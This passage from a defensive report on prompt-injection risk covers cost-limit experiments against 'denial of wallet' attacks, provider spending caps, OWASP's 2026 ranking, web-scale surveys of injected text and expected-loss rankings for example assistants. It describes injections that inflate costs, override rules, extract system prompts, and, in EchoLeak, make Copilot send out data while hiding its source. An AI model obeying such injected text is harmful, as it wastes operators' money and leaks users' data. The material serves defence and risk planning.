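In the long session from the earlier cost example, the first prompt has 1,000 tokens and each tool return has 4,000, so the second prompt has 5,000. This growth of 4,000 tokens is under 10,000, but it triggers the growth limit because it is more than 2,000 and four times the first prompt. By then the host has paid for only 1,000 tokens if it counts them before sending, or 6,000 if it waits for the provider's count. Without limits, the 20-call session used 780,000.

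The next table shows when each limit alone would stop this session, at $5 per million input tokens and ignoring generated text.

| Limit | Call at which it triggers | Input tokens including that call |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 2nd | 6,000 |
| Money | 4th | 28,000 |
| Prompt size | 6th | 66,000 |
| Tool steps | 6th | 66,000 |

The growth limit triggers first here, but it depends on the length of the first prompt. If the developer lengthened the system prompt so that the first call had 2,000 tokens, each return would add only twice that amount and the growth limit would never trigger. The money limit would still stop the session at the fourth call.

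None of the four would stop the attack by Kumar and colleagues on the shop's assistant. The planted problem adds little to the prompt, needs no tools, and raises the cost of an answer from one cent to only about five. The shop needs a separate limit on generated tokens per call, including reasoning tokens, and a spending limit based on its own normal costs, perhaps three cents per question rather than ten. If the token limit is tight, however, the model may use up its tokens on the planted problem and return an incomplete or empty answer, which the shop still pays for.

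### What the limits stopped

Zhang and colleagues replayed the token counts of 41 recorded attacks under three settings of the limits, and each setting stopped all 41. No model ran during the replays, so neither the agent nor the attacker could react. In 25 live attack sessions, the limits stopped 23 before the next model call. The provider rejected the other two as too large before they reached the limits.

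The growth limit triggered first in 40 of the 41 replays. When the researchers removed it, five of the six kinds of attack ran for two to four more turns and cost several times as much before another limit stopped them. The researchers also built seven sessions to test the limits individually. Most were designed to stay below the growth limit, and other limits stopped these. The most expensive of the seven cost $0.105.

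The growth limit triggered falsely in two of 1,050 harmless runs (210 tasks on each of five models), or 0.19%. At that rate, the shop would interrupt about 190 of 100,000 harmless conversations. Both false alarms came from sessions with a very short first prompt. The 0.19% rate covers only the growth limit, not all four limits together.

A plain ceiling of 20,000 tokens per prompt stopped all six kinds of attack in the same runs, with no false alarms. But it acted later than a variant of the growth limit, at turn 4.7 on average compared with turn 2.3, and let through about 26% of the attack compared with 5%. A small team could reasonably start with the ceiling, which takes a few lines of code.

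### Interrupted work

Zhang and colleagues ran 60 legitimate workflows of eight to 12 steps, such as reconciling data or reviewing a policy, and the moderate limit on tool steps interrupted every one at the sixth turn. They then applied the limit only when the retained text was also growing abnormally. The revised limit interrupted none of the 60, although the $0.10 spending limit still stopped seven. The full set of limits still stopped all 41 attacks. However, the researchers had used the same 60 workflows to design the change.

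They next tested the money limit alone on 24 other workflows, each with ten steps. Thirteen finished under a fixed $0.10 limit, and 22 finished when the limit could rise to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the agent made progress. The host checked progress against the expected results, because an attacker could inject a false report of progress into a tool return.

The flexible schedule also allowed up to 60% more spending, so this comparison doesn't show that checking progress helped. At least half of the sessions under that schedule cost more than $0.11, so a fixed limit of $0.16 might have done just as well. Caching also affected the result, since eight of the nine interruptions under the fixed limit happened when the fixed-limit session ran first on a workflow and had less cached text to reuse.

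The test does show how wasteful a slightly low limit can be. All nine interruptions came after the agent had completed nine of the ten steps. Sessions cost less on average under the fixed limit, at $0.099 compared with $0.113 under the flexible one. But including failures, each finished task cost about $0.18 under the fixed limit and $0.12 under the flexible one. A developer can avoid this by looking up the costs of successful tasks in last month's log and setting the limit well above nearly all of them.

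### Keeping, deleting or summarising old tool returns

Limits stop a session after it has become expensive. The host can also reduce the cost earlier by replacing old tool returns with shorter text, since the provider otherwise bills for them again at every call. Zhang and colleagues compared three treatments: keeping every return in full, replacing each old return with a short note of where it came from, and replacing it with a summary of its facts. Ordinary code wrote the summaries, so they needed no extra model call.

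The experiment used 12 tasks with three tool steps each, on models hosted by Groq and Mistral. In one version, each tool result repeated the facts so far, so the agent didn't need the earlier results. In the other, each result contained a different fact that the agent needed at the end.

| Treatment of old returns | Tasks finished when the agent needed old returns | Extra cost of keeping everything instead, when it didn't |
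|---|---|---|
| Keep | At least 10 of 12 with each provider | – |
| Delete | 2 of 12 with each provider | 22% (Groq), 36% (Mistral) |
| Summarise | 11 of 12 (Groq), 10 of 12 (Mistral) | 21% (Groq), 30% (Mistral) |

Summarising saved nearly as much as deleting and finished about as many tasks as keeping everything. The difference was only about a hundredth of a cent per session because the sessions were short, and it should grow in longer ones.

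The summaries worked well partly because the facts were in known places in each return, where the code could find them. The shop could do the same with order records by keeping the order number, date and status. A product review has no such structure, so summarising one would take another model, which would cost money and be exposed to any injected text. The shop could instead keep a fixed number of words from each review, and fetch the review again if a later step needs it.

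### Provider limits, quotas and alerts

A per-session limit can't stop thousands of slightly expensive answers spread across many sessions, so the operator also needs a limit on total spending. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes a spend alert, which only sends a notification, from a hard limit, which makes requests fail for the rest of the month. Developers can set either for the whole organisation or for one project. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, customers on its standard tiers have monthly caps between $500 and $200,000, and can set lower caps for themselves and for individual workspaces.

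Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a cap on one service in one project. The cap sends emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget, then pauses the service. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* describes a similar cap for Gemini projects. Amazon Web Services budgets can send notifications or automatically block an account from adding resources.

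A monthly cap limits the bill but can turn a cost attack into an outage. Suppose the shop sets a cap of $400. It normally spends about $7 a day, but on the tenth evening an injected review raises this to $286 a day. The shop reaches the cap a little over a day later, and the assistant stays off for almost three weeks unless someone raises the cap. If the customer and staff assistants were in separate projects, only one of them would stop.

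AWS also limits individual agent runs. Its *Observability and cost controls* gives defaults of 75 steps and one hour, with no token budget. If the application kept every return, the example session could reach about 11 million input tokens in 75 calls and cost $56. Setting a token budget wouldn't directly prevent this, because AWS counts only output tokens towards it.

Rate limits cap use per minute, but they are usually too high to control a small operator's costs. Anthropic's lowest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5 is two million input tokens a minute, or $10 a minute at the shop's flat price. Anthropic also bills for tokens read from its cache but doesn't count them toward this limit or its separate limit on sudden growth in use. An injection that makes an agent reread a long history could therefore raise the bill without reaching either limit.

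Quotas for individual users work against someone who attacks from their own account. OpenAI applies rate limits to organisations and projects, not users, so the shop would have to build quotas for its customers itself. For a company's own staff, Anthropic offers a gateway that caps each developer's daily, weekly and monthly spending and warns them at 75% and 95% of their cap. If the gateway can't reach its spending records, it lets requests through by default, though administrators can set it to block them. ChatGPT Enterprise has monthly limits per user. None of these quotas would help much against an injected review, because each of the 5,000 shoppers who trigger it might ask only one question.

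Alerts can cover every user, but they need to measure what drives the cost. Palo Alto Networks' *Potential denial of wallet abusing AI services* describes an alert that establishes a baseline of normal use over 30 days and looks for a sudden spike in requests. It could catch an agent stuck in a loop of model calls, but would probably miss an injection that makes each answer longer without adding requests. The product rates the alert as low or medium severity, so busy staff may not read it promptly.

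The shop can build a better alert from the token counts that come with each reply. It could calculate the average cost of the last 100 answers and alert someone if this exceeds three cents. It could also compare costs by source. If answers that used one review cost 40 cents each and the others cost one cent, the shop knows which text to examine.

| Control | What it covers | How late it acts |
|---|---|---|
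| Host limits on size, growth and steps | One session | Before the next call |
| Host limit on money | One session | After the call that crosses it |
| Anthropic gateway cap | One developer | At the next request after the developer passes the cap |
| OpenAI user limit in ChatGPT Enterprise | One user | May let the current task finish |
| OpenAI hard limit | Project or organisation | Slightly late; no stated time |
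| Google cap for Gemini projects | Project | About 10 minutes |
| Google Cloud spend cap | One service in a project | Not instant; running requests finish |
| Palo Alto Networks alert | Requests to a model | Checks 10-minute periods; stops nothing |
| AWS budget | Depends on the budget | Updates typically 8–12 hours apart |

The cost of a delay depends on how fast money is being lost. The injected review costs the shop $2,000 a week, or about $12 an hour, so a ten-minute delay would cost it $2 and a 12-hour delay would cost it $143. A company whose agents were wasting $1,000 an hour would lose $167 in ten minutes and $12,000 in 12 hours.

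Google makes customers pay for any overrun during the delay. In a forum post titled *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a developer reported that spending in May 2026 reached €1,006.55 despite a limit of €600. This account is unverified and describes unauthorised use, not prompt injection, but it is still a good reason to follow Google Cloud's advice and set a cap below the amount the company can afford to lose.

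### Who is responsible for the limits

Zhang and colleagues argue that the host application has to set the limits. The server behind a tool doesn't have the customer's budget, and the model provider can count tokens but can't tell whether the task still needs an earlier tool result. Only the host has both pieces of information and decides whether to make another call.

The researchers reported the problem to five organisations, including the maintainers of the Python software kit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. The maintainers closed the report because they think the host application should limit returned text. Mistral, Groq, LangChain and LlamaIndex were still reviewing theirs when the paper appeared.

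Developers can't count on their tools to cap runaway costs. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public repositories for MCP servers and the software that connects to them, and could verify a safeguard in only 17 (18%). Nine repositories limited steps, seven limited the rate of requests, five limited prompt size and one limited cost. None had all four kinds of limit. These counts overstate the protection, because the study counted a limit on the number of requests as a growth safeguard, although it doesn't stop a prompt from growing.

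The audit could miss limits that operators set outside the code. It also covered only tool servers, and the researchers think the limits belong in host applications. The audit is therefore weak evidence of how many finished products are unprotected.

At the shop, the developer should build the session limits, and one named person should be responsible for the monthly cap. That person needs permission to change the cap and a deputy to cover holidays, since spending can reach the cap on a Saturday night.

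### What to do after a cap fires

If a session reaches its limit, the host should stop calling tools and either give the customer a short answer from the information it already has or pass the conversation to a person. It should save the completed steps so that someone can finish the task without paying for them again. It also has to check for half-finished actions, such as cancelling an order without placing the replacement.

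If a monthly cap blocks requests, the developer first has to find out which one. OpenAI's error codes distinguish between limits the developer set, OpenAI's own usage limit, and prepaid credit that has run out. Anthropic warns that retries fail until access resumes, so the application should stop retrying and show customers another way to get help.

Before restoring service, the shop should sort recent sessions by cost and check whether the model read the same text in the expensive ones. If so, the shop can remove that text and replay a few of those sessions to confirm the cause. If not, the cause may be a faulty retry loop or an increase in customers. Calls that appear in the provider's usage records but not in the shop's log suggest a stolen key, which the shop should revoke at once.

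The shop can then raise the cap by a few days' normal spending, so that a second attack would reach it quickly. Google Cloud allows this increase only after someone lifts the cap by hand. If they lift it without also increasing the amount, the cap won't take effect again until the next month. The service can take up to an hour to return to normal.

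## Deciding which outcome to guard against first

An operator should first guard against the outcome likely to do the most harm overall, which depends on how often it happens and how much harm it does each time. The operator can usually estimate the harm per incident from the application's data, tools and settings. The frequency is much harder to estimate, because the public figures count disclosed flaws, expert opinions or pieces of injected text rather than successful attacks on real victims.

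### How OWASP ranks the risks

OWASP's earlier lists relied on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, it tested that judgement against real incidents (OWASP, 2026). According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automated classifiers found that 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of each result and the incidents for one quarter, because the project leaders didn't want one unusual year of imperfect data to outweigh the views of hundreds of experts.

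The vote and the incident data agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which came second. They differed most on misinformation, meaning wrong output that looks credible. It finished seventh, although practitioners ranked it near the bottom and it was near the top in the incident data. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten based on incidents alone.

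OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that OWASP calls this a "defense effect". The explanation is plausible, but a low count can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if attacks were rare. Classification may also play a part. If an injection leaked customer data, a classifier could reasonably file the incident under disclosure, the effect, rather than injection, the cause. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them, which is hard to reconcile with defences keeping the count low.

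With these weights, prompt injection needed a large lead in the vote to stay first. Suppose it scored 100 in the vote and 5 on incidents, on an invented scale from 0 to 100, while sensitive information disclosure scored 70 and 90. Prompt injection would win narrowly, with 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 5 = 76.25 points against 75. If disclosure had scored 75 in the vote, it would have come first. Prompt injection's first place therefore mainly reflects how strongly practitioners feel about it.

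The ranking is only a rough guide to the three outcomes, and it has no entry for rule override. Context leakage has the best support because the vote and the incidents agree on sensitive information disclosure. But that entry also includes leaks without injection, such as when a user types confidential data into a model that later reveals it. Unbounded consumption likewise includes costs from stolen keys and agents stuck in loops.

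### Injected text on the open web

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages every month. Software first looked for phrases typical of injections. Google's Gemini model then classified each passage as a real injection or something else, such as part of an article about injection, and people reviewed the results.

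Google found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, and instructions for AI systems to stay away or to summarise a page in a certain way. One page had an injection meant to lure AI readers to a second page that never finished loading, apparently to waste their resources. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were simple and often looked like experiments by the site's owner. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

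In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published 12 cases from its own monitoring. They included pages written to make agents send money or buy running shoes. Unit 42 also described a page it had first reported in December 2025, which was designed to get a scam advertisement past an AI reviewer. Across all its detections, the most common aims were irrelevant output (28.6%) and data destruction (14.2%). Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten more cases, aimed at fraud, data destruction, theft of access keys and denial of service.

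The academic paper *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives better numbers. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases, then reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searching two services that index internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387. The table shows what the injections were meant to achieve. Its rows add up to more than the total because one injection can have several aims.

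| Aim | Injections | Hosts (separate web servers or sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the model's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain a system prompt or other secrets | 13 | 10 |

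Most of this injected text is meant to cause something like a rule override, such as making a model write nonsense or praise a product instead of doing its task. Thirteen injections, fewer than one in 1,000, were meant to extract confidential text, and nine of those targeted the system prompt.

Denial of wallet has no row of its own, but one recurring text is an instruction to repeat something endlessly. It appears 1,023 times, almost 80 times as often as text meant to extract secrets. It is on 1,018 hosts, and almost the same number of hosts use one unusual response header, a line that a server sends along with a page. One operator or piece of software therefore probably accounts for nearly all of these cases, and the purpose may well be to deter scrapers rather than run up a bill. An application that gives the model only a page's visible text would never pass the header on.

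The outdoor shop should pay most attention to text that visitors can add to a site. In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed about 81% of the injections themselves. Another 220 injections (1.8%), on 127 pages, were in comments and other user contributions, which are the closest match to an injected product review.

Neither Google nor Unit 42 reports a real victim of the injections it found. Unit 42 describes indirect injection as "actively weaponized", but knows of no confirmed case in which one fooled a working ad checker. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections they had found by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models that received only a page's plain text did so 8% of the time. The rate was lower when models received a page's full code, partly because many of those runs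 failed because the input was too long. The models had no tools, so the test shows that text already on the web can change an answer, but not that it can make an agent spend money or send out data.

These searches cover public pages but not email, company files or most social media, and they would miss a site that shows its injection only to AI agents. The 13 attempts to obtain secrets are very weak evidence of how often attackers try to steal secrets through an assistant that reads email. An attacker who wants one company's contracts can email the injection to that company and has no reason to publish it.

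### What gets reported

Researchers have good reasons to publish leaks, because a leak in a well-known product brings them credit, sometimes a reward from the vendor, and perhaps customers if their employer sells security software. Even a flaw that nobody has exploited, such as EchoLeak, can get an entry in a public vulnerability database and may then be counted as an incident.

Some collections define incidents even more broadly. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, includes attacks that researchers have only demonstrated, and one entry for each test in a tool that scans models for weaknesses. OWASP (2025) also combined documented exploits with research findings in its round-up for the second quarter of 2025. These collections may differ from the data behind the 2026 ranking, but anyone who uses an incident count should first check how many entries describe attacks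 that had a victim. The public dataset makes this easier by giving each entry a category, such as "real-world" or "research".

Data thefts are probably underreported, because the thief has no reason to publish and the victim may never notice. Published leaks are therefore a better guide to which products researchers have examined than to how often attackers steal data.

The public learns about rule overrides mainly through screenshots, as it did with the Chevrolet chatbot's one-dollar offer, so the public record overrepresents funny failures compared with discounts that users got and didn't publicize.

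Denial of wallet produces nothing for people to post online. The operator may blame the higher bill on a busy month, a faulty loop or a stolen key, which may be one reason why the search for billing incidents found many accidents but no confirmed attack. A missing spending limit in one company's application also wouldn't normally appear in a vulnerability database, because it isn't a flaw in a product that others use.

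The shop shouldn't turn any of these public counts into probabilities. Its own data are more useful. If staff read 3,000 randomly chosen reviews and find no injected text, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one review in 1,000 contains text they would recognise as an injection.

### How one outcome can lead to another

A rule override can support a leak. In EchoLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on Copilot, the injected email made Copilot send out data and also stopped it from naming the email as a source.

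The evidence that a leaked system prompt helps with later overrides is weaker. According to Invicti, OWASP says that exposing hidden context makes other risks worse, for example by letting an attacker who knows the rules target an injection more precisely. Unit 42 also warns that a leaked prompt can help attackers write jailbreaks, but none of its 12 cases is an example. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, an injection worked more often with an extracted prompt, but the injection's wording had also changed. The link is likely, but this evidence doesn't support a reliable estimate of its size.

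A leak can also raise costs if it reveals the operator's access key. Forcepoint's cases include text written to steal keys, which would be the start of such an attack. If the only limit on an agent's steps is an instruction in its prompt, an injection that overrides that instruction also removes the limit on costs.

The operator can include such links in a ranking by adding the later loss, multiplied by its probability, to the cost of the outcome that made it possible. Suppose a leaked prompt costs the shop $200 in staff time and has a 10% chance of leading to an override that costs $3,000. The leak should then count as $200 + 0.1 × $3,000 = $500.

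### Ranking the risks of a public shop assistant

Expected yearly loss is the number of events per year multiplied by the loss per event. The number of events is mostly guesswork, so the operator should start with the loss per event and ask what the assistant could do at worst if an injection succeeded. This fits OWASP's main advice for 2026, which is to assume that someone will fool the model and build the system so that nothing important breaks when that happens.

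Suppose the shop's public assistant reads product pages and reviews but no customer records. It can't issue discount codes, and its system prompt contains no secrets. The shop has no spending cap and checks its costs only when the monthly bill arrives. The denial of wallet loss is based on the earlier example, in which an injected review adds about $280 a day to costs. All the figures are invented.

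| Outcome | Events per year | Loss per event | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of wallet, unnoticed for 30 days | 0.5 | $8,400 | $4,200 |
| Rule override that spreads online | 0.2 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Rule override with a minor effect | 20 | $50 | $1,000 |
| Leak of the system prompt | 1 | $500 | $500 |

Denial of wallet comes first, ahead of the two kinds of rule override, which total $3,000. However, an alert that lets staff stop the extra spending within a day would change the order. The attack would be just as frequent, but the shop's loss per event would fall by 97%, to $280. That would reduce the expected loss to $140 a year and put denial of wallet last.

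Dave Hayes and Larry Maccherone disagree in ReversingLabs about how to contain damage. Hayes, of FusionAuth, which makes login software, wants to restrict what a fooled agent can reach. Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, worries that companies will just add more approval steps, and would rather they notice failures quickly and correct the cause. Quick detection is almost enough to contain the shop's bill, but it works less well for a leak because the shop can't get the data back.

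The order also changes if the assistant can issue discount codes and the checkout doesn't enforce the 10% limit. A code for 60% off a $300 tent costs the shop $150 more than a permitted one. If a deals forum spreads the trick and customers use it 200 times before anyone notices, the shop loses $30,000. If this happened once in three years, the expected loss would be $10,000 a year, and rule override would rank first with or without a spending alert.

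### Ranking the risks of an internal assistant that reads mail

The second assistant is for staff only. It reads company mail and supplier contracts, can send email and shows links in its replies. The host application limits the cost of each session, and the provider account has a monthly cap. These figures are also invented.

| Outcome | Events per year | Loss per event | Expected loss per year |
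|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of mail or contracts | 0.1 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Rule override, such as a misleading reply | 4 | $500 | $2,000 |
| Denial of wallet | 0.5 | $1,000 | $500 |

Leakage ranks first by a wide margin. The estimate of one leak in ten years could easily be wrong, but the expected loss from leaks would fall to that of rule overrides only if leaks happened as rarely as once in 100 years. The company can therefore be fairly confident of the order without knowing the precise rate. A small company that could not survive a $200,000 loss should put leakage first even if the expected losses were equal.

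Several facts could still change the order. For example, if the company allowed email only to staff and removed outside links, images and every other way for data to leave, leaks might fall to one every 200 years. The expected loss from leaks would then be $1,000 a year, less than the expected loss from rule overrides.

If the assistant could also pay invoices, an override could send money to a criminal. One diverted payment of $60,000 every two years would cost an average of $30,000 a year, more than the leaks. The company could reduce this risk by setting the payment software to accept only bank accounts that staff had already checked.

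Denial of wallet would matter much more if the company removed the limits and let agents process mail unattended. Agents that wasted $1,000 an hour over a 60-hour weekend would cost $60,000. If this happened once every two years, the expected loss would again be $30,000 a year. A hard cap that stopped the agents at $2,000 would reduce the expected loss to $1,000 a year.

How long each protection takes to set up also affects what to do first. A developer might set a spending cap in an hour, so it makes sense to do that on the first day, even where leakage is the greater danger.
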